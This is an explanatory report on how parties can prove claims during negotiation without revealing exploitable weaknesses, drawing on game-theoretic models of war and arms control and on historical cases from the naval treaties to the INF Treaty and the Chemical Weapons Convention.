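# Disclosing enough to make a deal without exposing weaknesses a rival can exploit

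## Why making a deal can mean exposing a weakness

Parties to a negotiation usually have private information, which is facts about themselves that the other side does not know, such as the strength of an army or the content of a computer program. A deal may depend on one of these facts. Stating it rarely helps, because a party that would gain from lying would say the same thing. Economists therefore study verifiable disclosure, in which a party reveals information in a form the other side can check, so the party can withhold it but cannot fake it. This report calls the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier.

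Verifying a claim tends to reveal collateral information, meaning information beyond whether the claim is true. An inspector who comes to count tanks also sees where they are, and an auditor who reads source code to confirm one property may learn how to copy or break the code. In arms control, this produces what political scientists call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which monitoring good enough to prove compliance also gives the monitor a military advantage. Companies face a similar problem, and AI systems that bargain on someone's behalf may too.

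### A weak point in one of two places

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, built a small example that shows most of the difficulty. It appears in their 2023 paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, and adapts a model of war from Slantchev and Tarar (2011), *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. The original uses letters for the quantities, and the numbers here are illustrative.

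Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. The winner takes the whole territory, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Only country 2 knows how strong its army is. Country 1 puts the chance that it is strong at 0.25.

A weak country 2 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so it accepts any offer of 0.2 or more. A strong one expects 0.6 and holds out for that. Country 1 therefore has two offers worth considering:

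- Offer 0.6. Country 2 accepts whatever its strength, and country 1 keeps 0.4.
- Offer 0.2. A weak country 2 accepts, leaving country 1 with 0.8. A strong one fights, and country 1 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from the war. On average this gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

Country 1 makes the low offer. Slantchev and Tarar show that the low offer is best as long as the believed chance of a strong opponent is below a threshold, which is the gap between the two winning probabilities divided by the sum of that gap and both sides' war costs. Here the threshold is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and country 1's belief of 0.25 is well below it. If country 2 is in fact strong, it refuses, and the resulting war destroys 0.2 of value that the two countries could have shared.

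Letting inspectors assess country 2's army would remedy this, but it would also reveal to country 1 which of two places is country 2's weak point. Country 1 can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war over the territory. If it hits the weak point, country 1 gains 0.15 and country 2 loses 0.3. If it hits the other place, country 1 loses 0.2. Without an inspection, country 1 has an even chance of choosing correctly, so the expected payoff of a sneak attack is 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.025, and it doesn't launch one. After an inspection, country 1 knows where to strike and is sure to gain 0.15.

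| What happens when country 2 is strong | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, war | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Inspection, offer of 0.6, strike | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Inspection, offer of 0.8, strike | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Inspection, offer of 0.7, no strike | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Once country 1 knows it faces a strong army, it offers 0.6, the least that country 2 will accept, and then strikes. Country 2 ends up with 0.3, half of what it expects from war. Even if country 1 offered 0.8, giving country 2 the entire 0.2 that peace saves, country 2 would end up with 0.5, still less than it expects from war. So a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out and fights.

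If country 2 lost only 0.1 from the strike, some offers would be generous enough to make inspection worthwhile. But country 1 would have no reason to make them after the inspectors had reported, because country 2 would by then accept 0.6. In the model as analysed in an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), any loss from the strike is enough to keep a strong country 2 silent. Setting the loss above 0.2 only ensures that the result holds however the two countries divide the gains from peace.

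Both countries do better in the last row of the table than in war, but they cannot reach that outcome because country 1 cannot be trusted not to exploit the weak point. Conditional disclosure could address this problem by letting a party reveal its private information only if the other side is bound to a stated response.

### Why states do not simply tell each other

The example belongs to a line of work that goes back to the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two players can split $100, or can each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will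 satisfy both.

Fully rational leaders can disagree that badly only if they have different information. If they do, each should realise that the other knows things they don't, and both could gain by sharing what they know. Fearon therefore tries to explain what stops them from doing so.

Part of his answer is bluffing. States want to avoid war, but they also want good terms, so a state that can win concessions by looking strong will claim to be strong whether or not it is. In his model, an announcement generally changes nothing if a state loses nothing by making it, because every kind of state would make whichever announcement brought the smallest demand from its rival. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was real, but Berlin had discounted it in advance. Three days earlier,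 the German secretary of state had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A state can make its words more believable by backing them with a burdensome action, such as mobilising troops. But such an action is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to take it, and that hesitation often comes from a real risk of war.

The other part of the answer is that states conceal their weak points, which Fearon illustrates with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far a decade of reform had improved its own army. Most historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia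 had. The Tsar saw no need to compromise because he and his advisers did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

Japan could not correct the mistake because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and convincingly explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win. One case cannot show how often this sort of secrecy causes wars. Fearon called the link between concealment and disagreements about power plausible, but said that nobody had yet worked out the theory. The weak-point example can be read as one piece of that theory.

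Fearon's second main cause of war is the commitment problem. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so a deal that both prefer to war can still fail if one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon treats this separately from private information, but the two problems are connected in the weak-point example, because the inspection that would give country 1 the information it lacks would also make its promise of restraint worthless. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a similar case, in which each country sends a general to tour the other's bases before they negotiate. Each side hides its secret weapons and its plans for surprise attack, since the visitor might learn about them, abandon the talks and use that knowledge to fight.

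Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that rational states cannot go to war over a disagreement about strength. Slantchev and Tarar replied that this conclusion comes from an assumption in Fey and Ramsay's models, which let either side impose peace on an opponent who strictly prefers to fight. The reply seems right here, because a strong country 2 that receives an offer of 0.2 can refuse it and has good reason to do so.

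### Why silence usually gives a party away

An older result in economics seems to imply that the problem should solve itself. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. So a seller with any apples does best to state the full count.

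The parties with the best news disclose it, which makes silence look worse and pushes those with the next best news to disclose, and so on. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide data about a product but cannot misreport it. If talking is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer's best policy is extreme scepticism, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

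Take the weak point out of the example and the argument works for countries too. A strong country 2 admits the inspectors and gets its offer of 0.6. Country 1 can then treat a refusal as proof of a weak army and offer 0.2, which a weak country accepts. Nobody fights. (With these numbers a strong country 2 gets 0.6 whether it discloses or fights, so its preference for disclosure is a thin one. An offer slightly above 0.6 would settle it.)

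If the weak point is put back, strong and weak countries both refuse inspection for the same reason. Country 1 therefore learns nothing from a refusal, so it keeps its belief of 0.25 and makes the low offer as before.

Grossman's seller doesn't have this problem because a buyer who learns that a box holds ninety apples can do nothing with the fact except pay more. The seller can also reveal the number of apples without revealing anything else. Country 2, however, must disclose everything or nothing, because its only proof of strength also reveals its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that if it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, unraveling would return and it would not need to put conditions on disclosure. This agrees with a more general result in *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication*, where Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez‐Richet (2014) identified a class of games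 in which full disclosure is possible exactly when the available evidence is rich enough.

Unraveling can also fail because disclosure is expensive, or because the verifier doesn't know whether the prover can prove anything, so silence could mean that the prover is unable to. In some games, the parties may stay silent even when disclosure is free and certainly possible. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite an auction in which every bidder pays its bid, win or lose, and neither of two firms reveals how much it values the prize in one equilibrium.

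### Attacked, copied or outbargained

In the weak-point example, the prover reveals where it is vulnerable and the verifier attacks there. The same problem can arise outside war. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise the case of an AI agent that can prove how it will behave only by handing over its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour). If the network has no cleanly separated parts, the agent can't show the relevant part and keep the rest private. The other side could then search the whole network for inputs that make the agent concede too much.

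Being copied is a different harm, since the verifier can learn a technique without doing anything hostile. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives conditions under which all private information is revealed, and examples where it is not. In one example, as DiGiovanni and Clifton describe it, a firm hides a secret technology that gives it an edge over its competitors, along with other information that would have been useful to share. The loss from being copied can outlast the deal, because a rival that has learned a technique still knows it after the contract ends.

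A rival can exploit a weakness through bargaining alone, without an attack or a theft. In Fearon's model, a state that knows exactly how little its rival would accept demands everything above that. If we change one number in the example, so that country 1 thinks country 2 has a strong army with probability 0.75, the low offer of 0.2 is worth 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 to country 1. That is less than the 0.4 it keeps by offering 0.6, so it offers 0.6. A weak country 2 accepts, though it would have settled for 0.2. If it had proved its true strength, it would have lost 0.4.

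How much a better verification method can help depends on what the prover fears. If it fears attack or copying, the damage usually comes from collateral information, which a narrower check can in principle avoid revealing. But if a weak country fears being outbargained, the damage comes from the claim being verified, so even a perfect instrument that revealed only the country's strength would cause the full 0.4 of damage.

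### Fixing a fact without showing it

Many of the methods for narrowing a check use a simple tool called a hash commitment, which is a short digital fingerprint of a file. A mathematical function turns the file into a string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. A good function makes it impractical to find a second file with the same fingerprint, or to work out the file from its fingerprint. The prover hands over the fingerprint first and the file later, or perhaps only part of what the fingerprint describes. The verifier recomputes the fingerprint to check whether anyone has swapped the file since then.

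Country 2 could use a fingerprint to record where its weak point lies without revealing it. But there are only two possible answers, so if it fingerprinted just the word "north" or "south", country 1 could fingerprint both words and see which one matched. The standard precaution is to add a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, and to keep that number secret until the file is opened.

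A hash commitment fixes the contents of a file but does not restrict what anyone does. To rule out the strike, Country 1 would need a commitment device, which is anything that binds a party in advance to act in a stated way. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as examples.

A fingerprint also does not make the file true. Country 2 could commit to an inventory of divisions that do not exist, and the fingerprint would still match when the file was opened, so someone has to compare the inventory with the actual army.

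## How much monitoring a deal needs and how much it can bear

Checking an inventory against the actual army requires letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) analyzes how much monitoring an arms deal needs and how much the inspected state can tolerate. Its puzzle is close to Fearon's. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals who both held back could settle their disputes on the same terms and keep the money. A state can prove that it isn't arming by opening its territory to inspectors, so the fear that a rival will cheat explains little unless we also know why states refuse inspection.

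The private information in this model is an action, because one state can't see whether the other is secretly building new weapons. Each state knows the other's strength, unlike in the weak-point example, where country 1 did not know how strong country 2 was.

### Who moves, and what each side can gain

Two states divide something worth 1 in every period, without end. One of them, the armer, could build new weapons. It is the prover, because it has to show that it isn't doing so. The other is the monitor, or verifier. Each period has four steps:

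1. The monitor offers a split or starts a conflict, which ends the game.
2. The armer chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also leads to conflict.
3. An armer that has accepted decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once, because the armer gains bargaining power by showing what it has.
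4. If the investment fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the armer is open.

"Conflict" stands for any costly response, from sanctions or limited strikes to an invasion or an arms race. New weapons improve the armer's prospects in a conflict and worsen the monitor's. Inspections can worsen the armer's prospects and improve the monitor's, because inspectors may recruit sources, choose targets or notice weaknesses. The model uses this effect of inspections to represent the transparency-security tradeoff.

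The symbols below are simpler than Coe and Vaynman's. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real pair of states.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on a payoff that arrives one period later | 0.95 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Present value of receiving 1 in every period | 20 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces the weapons | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one period's investment | 0.05 |
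| τ | Chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt | 0 when the armer is closed |
| N | Armer's payoff from conflict once it has the weapons | 18 |
| R | Armer's payoff with no deal | 8 |
| M | Monitor's payoff with no deal | 10 |

Without a deal, the armer keeps inspectors out and invests in weapons whenever it can. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* shows how to test whether the monitor will tolerate this or fight. Even if the monitor conceded nothing until the weapons arrived, an armer left in peace could expect (0.95 × 0.1 × 18 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 11.45. The monitor won't accept less than the 10 it gets from fighting now. Together they need at least 21.45, but peace with continued arming is worth only 19.66, the full 20 minus the expected cost of the investments. They therefore fight, which gives the monitor 10 and the armer 8 and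 destroys the remaining 2. If the armer had armed first, the monitor would have got only 1 from fighting.

The arming state closes its bases because it would fare worse in the fight if they were open. It is not trying to hide that it is arming, since everyone expects it to in this situation.

### Deals that need no inspectors

In a deal, the armer promises not to invest and the monitor rewards it with better offers. If the monitor catches it cheating, both go back to the no-deal outcome. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal when the monitor relies entirely on its own means, such as spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Their Proposition 2 states that a closed deal exists if and only if

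δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − R) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, meaning the expected gain from one period's investment minus its cost. S, the surplus the two states save by avoiding conflict, equals 1/(1 − δ) − M − R, which is 20 − 10 − 8 = 2 here. The monitor can't promise the armer a reward larger than S, because the monitor would do better by abandoning the deal.

A cheating armer loses this reward if its investment succeeds, which everyone sees, or if the investment fails and the monitor detects the attempt. The bracket on the left is the total probability of those two events.

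In the example, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × (18 − 8) − 0.05 = 0.9. With no detection, the left side of the inequality is only 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.19, so the armer would cheat and no closed deal is possible. If the monitor's own spies could detect about 42% of failed attempts, the two sides would be equal and a closed deal would work.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. It rises when a state could build the weapons faster or when the weapons would make a bigger difference. In their example, a deal that limits a state skilled in nuclear technology to a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than one that allows it none, because a few hidden warheads matter much more in the second case.

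### The floor and the ceiling

If the monitor can't reach the floor by its own means, the armer can make up the difference by letting inspectors in. This is an open deal, which has two conditions under Proposition 3.

The first is the inequality above, with the higher detection chance that inspectors provide. M and R also change, because a monitor that catches the armer cheating can now attack while it still has the benefit of what the inspectors saw. Write M′ and R′ for the two states' payoffs from a conflict that begins while the armer is open. (If attacking an open armer is no better for the monitor than the ordinary no-deal outcome, M and R stay as they were.)

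The second condition, rearranged as in the appendix's proof, is

M′ + [λN + (1 − λ)R − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

An armer under inspection can also leave the deal by expelling the inspectors and then arming in plain view. The term in brackets is its payoff from doing so. The monitor would respond immediately, but without the access that inspections gave it. The monitor can instead start a conflict while the armer is still open to inspection, and get M′. A deal has to give each state at least as much as it could get by leaving, so it is possible only if those two amounts add up to no more than the total value available.

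In the example, the armer would get about 8.95 by expelling the inspectors (0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.05/0.95), which leaves 11.05 for the monitor. If inspections raise the monitor's conflict payoff from 10 by more than 1.05, it would rather attack than keep the deal. This ceiling on monitoring is what Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

The ceiling can be expressed as a detection chance, τ, if full openness (τ = 1) moves s units of conflict value from the armer to the monitor and partial openness moves a proportional share. The first condition then becomes 0.19 + 1.71τ ≥ 0.9 + 0.095sτ, so τ must be at least 0.71 / (1.71 − 0.095s). The second condition requires τ to be at most 1.05 / s, and τ cannot exceed 1 because it is a probability.

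| Value that full openness shifts to the monitor | Floor | Ceiling | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Yes, within a narrow range |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.26 | No |

The minimum monitoring a deal needs equals the maximum it can bear at a shift of about 2.2, and beyond that no level of monitoring works. With a shift of 4, a detection chance of 0.6 is enough to deter secret cheating, but the monitor could then get 12.4 from an attack. Adding the armer's 8.95 gives 21.35, more than the 20 available. Cutting the detection chance to 0.2 lowers the monitor's figure to 10.8, but the armer would then need about 10.87 to resist cheating. The total is still too high, so the states fight and lose the 2 units that a deal would have saved.

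The floor also rises slowly as the shift grows, because a monitor with a better attack available must receive more under the deal, which leaves less to reward the armer. Letting the states negotiate how open the armer should be doesn't help when the ceiling is below the floor, because every level they could agree on fails at least one of the conditions.

### What would happen without the tradeoff

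If inspections gave the monitor no advantage in a conflict, there would be no ceiling on the monitoring a deal could bear, and the armer could admit as many inspectors as the monitor needs. Coe and Vaynman state in Corollary 2 that some level of monitoring short of certain detection would then always support a deal. A fairly good chance of detection is enough to deter the armer from cheating because it strictly prefers the deal to conflict.

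They conclude from this that a deal remains possible however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, an armer that broke the deal would face the same response as one that never made a deal, so the monitor would lose no military ground by making the deal.

That conclusion relies on the assumption that periods are short, which keeps the chance of success in any one period small. If λ in the example rises above about 0.21 and everything else stays the same, even perfect monitoring with no leakage fails. The armer gets one attempt before the monitor can respond, and that attempt is now likely enough to succeed to be worth making. The corollary therefore applies to cases where a monitor can learn of cheating and respond before it is likely to succeed.

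*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development, and explicitly includes the time left to answer a secret advance. The shorter that time, the more monitoring it takes to deter such an advance. If the two countries are level and merely pulling ahead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring is enough.

Where the monitor can respond in time, Corollary 2 implies that deals fail because the monitor can't promise not to exploit what it learns, as in the weak-point example, rather than simply because arming is hidden. If it could make that promise, the armer could allow enough monitoring to reveal any hidden arming. Instead, the armer limits access, and the monitor has to guess whether the armer is secretly arming.

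### What makes the tradeoff severe

In the model, the tradeoff is severe when better detection quickly improves the monitor's prospects in a conflict. In practice, how quickly they improve depends on how far inspectors must intrude to reach a given chance of catching a violation, and on what they will see in the process.

Monitoring has to be more intrusive when the item is small, can be made quickly at many sites, or resembles civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive fuel of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Fissile material is made slowly in a few large reactors and enrichment plants, so inspectors know where to go. Turning it into a weapon is a small, quick job that a state could do at many military bases and pass off as work on conventional explosives. Inspectors checking the second ban would have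 to enter far more places that hold unrelated secrets.

How much an inspection reveals also depends on the state being inspected. Inspectors learn little of military value at a civilian plant in a country whose press already reports on the armed forces. In a closed state where the army runs the plant and also protects the regime, the same visit could expose corruption, dissent in the ranks or the true condition of other weapons. Open societies are also easier to watch from outside, so Coe and Vaynman expect pairs of open rivals to reach more deals.

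Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, used this reasoning to sort technologies by two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on what the item looks like, how a state develops it, where the state deploys it, and how fast the state can convert the civilian version. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A widely used item sits beside many others and shares parts and methods with them, so an inspector who examines one drone may learn the weak points of several other kinds of drone.

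In Coe and Vaynman's model, if a technology is hard to distinguish, inspectors need more access to achieve the minimum monitoring a deal requires. If it is highly integrated, each bit of access reveals more, which lowers the amount of monitoring the deal can bear.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles. Long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspections are risky, but states can often rely on their own intelligence. Warships |
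| Hard to distinguish | Deals need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. Nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no deals. Cyber weapons, drones |

Nuclear technology shows why it helps to separate how much monitoring a deal needs from how much it can bear. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a treaty needs inspectors inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity, so inspecting one reveals little about tanks or aircraft.

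Vaynman and Volpe applied the scheme to 24 weapons technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. Five episodes fall in the dead zone, and only one of those produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Only two fall in the favourable corner, both from the American and Soviet rivalry in rockets and space, so there is little evidence for the claim about easy cases. Sixteen of the rest fall in a single category. The researchers assigned the scores using their own judgment, and they say that politics and the balance of power also shape outcomes.

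The technologies that switched category are better evidence. Long-range missiles became easier to tell from space rockets around 1970, when the superpowers put them in silos, and limits on missiles followed. Satellites became harder to classify and more widely used during the 1970s, and repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The same two governments negotiated in both cases, so the difference is harder to attribute to which governments were involved. Their relations worsened at the end of the 1970s, but the first anti-satellite talks had already stalled over verification.

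Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, while *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that limits on artificial superintelligence could succeed even with a less than ideal tradeoff.

Better instruments can ease the tradeoff by letting a monitor see more from outside. A good enough satellite makes a closed deal possible without inspectors. But the same instruments can help a spy. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, proposes judging a new technology by its effect on unilateral monitoring, whether the monitor can demonstrate control over the information it collects, and whether the technology makes concealment easier. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that better analysis lets a monitor extract more collateral information from the same data, including data it stored years before. The inspected state then has reason to release less, so improving the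 monitor's abilities can make a deal harder to reach.

### How far the assumptions matter

Coe and Vaynman assume that the monitor may miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would leave their results largely unchanged, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because the monitored state might be punished even if it were honest. How low the rate must be depends on the punishment. If a single alarm ended the deal for good, a false-alarm rate of 5% per period would end an honestly kept deal after 20 periods on average.

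They also leave out the cost of running inspections, on the grounds that it is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming or war. Gan's model instead includes the expense of monitoring but leaves out what monitoring reveals. It also produces a minimum and a maximum level of monitoring. In Gan's main example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, and deterring cheating at the start of the pause requires monitoring that would produce about 0.032 findings of cheating per month. The countries are willing to pay for up to 0.056. If monitoring costs twice as much, they will pay for only 0.028, which is less than deterrence requires, so the deal fails.

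Gan chose the costs and national payoffs for illustration, so the example shows that expense alone can prevent a deal, not that it often does. Real states would face both ceilings, and the lower one would limit how much monitoring they could accept. Gan also points out that the floor may offer little protection. It makes cheating not worth the risk, but at 0.032 findings per month, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it.

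Coe and Vaynman also assume that anything inspectors reveal can only hurt the inspected state, because the state would already have published whatever helped it, much as Grossman's seller announces a full box of apples. This reasoning is less convincing when good and bad news are revealed together, as they were for country 2 in the weak-point example.

Both states in the model also know how much an inspection would shift the balance between them. A monitor that underestimates the shift could mistake the other state's fear of inspection for a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman interpret American views of Iraq before the 2003 war this way.

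The main model has only one state that can arm, but most rivalries have two. Coe and Vaynman extend it to cover this, and the main results survive. For a closed deal, each state must receive enough to resist its own temptation, and both rewards come out of the same surplus:

δS ≥ T₁ / [λ₁ + τ₁(1 − λ₁)] + T₂ / [λ₂ + τ₂(1 − λ₂)]

T is each state's temptation, as on the right side of the earlier inequality. Suppose each state gets 9 with no deal and 19 if it alone obtains the new weapons, with the other numbers unchanged. The surplus is still 2 and each temptation is still 0.9, but both states now need to detect about 94% of failed attempts, whereas a single monitor needed to detect 42%. The extension preserves the model's logic, but the minimum detection rate is much higher in this example.

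The same floor applies to a mutual open deal if inspections leak nothing. If they leak, watching one state more closely reduces the reward it needs for staying honest, but it may also increase what its rival could gain by attacking. If this tradeoff is too severe for either state, no deal in which both accept inspection can survive. A state with nothing sensitive near its weapons can therefore end up in an arms race because its rival has a lot to hide.

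## What inspectors were allowed to see in arms control

Governments have argued about inspections for about a century, and their records show what officials on each side feared revealing. Coe and Vaynman test their model against the arms talks between the two world wars, several Cold War negotiations, and Iraq after 1991. Governments agreed most easily when neither side had to admit inspectors.

### Counting ships and silos from outside

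The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships. Spies and newspaper reports were enough to check whether each signatory was keeping to its allowance, because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this unimportant because they would soon notice a large one. The treaties provided for no inspectors, so the signatories disclosed nothing else. The limits held until the mid-1930s, and Germany and Japan later abandoned them.

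Satellites later did the same job for missiles. In 1964, the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current numbers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked the idea of inspections too, because an inspector who examined a re-entry vehicle (the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere) might learn about the warhead and how it was meant to get past defences.

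Eight years later, the two governments signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers and relied on satellites to check compliance. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for this success. But a freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a large American lead, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up. Better satellites let the two sides check the deal, but they don't fully explain why Moscow had come to want one.

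### What Britain did not want France to see

The same powers that limited battleships failed to limit armies and air forces. Such limits would have required a state to show that its aircraft factories were not building bombers and that its trained reservists were not in effect an army. Outsiders could not tell without inspecting. The victors of the First World War had checked these things in Germany through constant supervision, which even the French admitted had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement, but Britain refused.

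British cabinet papers explain the refusal. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. A year later, the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about France, an ally, as well as about enemies. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. American officials also worried that Japan might learn from inspections how weakly they were defending the Philippines.

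Britain's secret was how far its weapons stocks were below the limit, so an inspector counting them to confirm compliance would have discovered it. A check that reported only that Britain was within the limit would have protected it, but inspectors in the 1930s had to see the stocks to count them.

### Three inspections or seven

Underground testing was the hard part of the talks on a nuclear test ban. An underground explosion shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does, and scientists could not always tell the two apart with the instruments of the early 1960s. Someone would have to visit the site to settle a doubtful case.

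The Soviet Union accepted a few inspection visits in principle, and by early 1963 it was offering three a year while the United States was asking for seven. Soviet negotiators said that compulsory visits amounted to espionage because they would collect information unrelated to testing. A secret paper written that year for the US arms control agency acknowledged that access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and so help an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. It also said that Soviet leaders objected to any authority on their soil that they did not control.

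The gap never closed. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and left underground tests alone.

Fear of spying explains why the Soviet Union would not let inspectors roam, but it explains less convincingly why the two sides were four visits a year apart. If the Soviet Union could safely allow three visits, it is hard to see why seven would have been ruinous. It is just as hard to see why the United States could trust seven but not three.

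### How the INF Treaty let inspectors in

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. Each side had to prove that it had destroyed its missiles and was not making more. But the Soviet factory that made the banned SS-20 also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Soviet inspectors in the United States might have learned about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

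In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union replied that inspectors would use them to "discover the strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons". American officials then began to consider what the proposal would mean at home. Critics in the government called it the "Fruit Loops" plan, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory, and the CIA recommended having no inspections at all. By 1987 the positions had nearly reversed. Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the Americans wanted to keep inspectors at the gate.

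The final treaty relied on several devices that limited what an inspector could see.

| Device | How the INF Treaty used it | What it protected |
|---|---|---|
| Site list | Inspectors could visit only places that the two sides had declared | Every other base and factory |
| Quota | Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15, then 10 | Knowledge that builds up over repeated visits |
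| Notice period | Inspectors announced their arrival at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only after landing. The host then had nine hours to take them there | Unrelated equipment, which the host had time to cover |
| Portal monitoring | Inspectors stayed outside one factory on each side and checked what came out | The inside of the factory |
| Radiation measurement | A scanner X-rayed part of a missile inside its closed canister | The rest of the missile's design |

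The SS-20 and the SS-25 were made at the same factory and had almost the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. Inspectors there could tell them apart by using a scanner to X-ray the second stage, without opening the canister. At missile bases, inspectors could count neutrons instead, since an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. The Soviet side watched the equipment closely and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

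Inspecting only listed sites would not reveal a missile hidden elsewhere, and American officials knew that the Soviet Union could conceal some violations. They accepted this risk because they judged that they could still detect cheating on a scale that mattered.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to lose. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would find weak and disorganised Soviet divisions and "see all that shame". The civilian leaders outvoted him. According to Coe and Vaynman, they had concluded that the generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military strength. Some of the secrecy had protected the army from scrutiny by its own government, a problem that a better scanner could not have solved.

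### Shrouds in chemical plants, and no inspectors for biology

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers far more sites than the INF Treaty did, because ordinary chemical plants can make ingredients for weapons. Members declare their relevant plants and stocks, and inspectors visit them routinely. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not.

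That right worried the governments that had asked for it. In 1984, the US Defense Department favoured unimpeded access to all military and government-owned sites. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that any country could then get into an unrelated secret facility just by filing a complaint.

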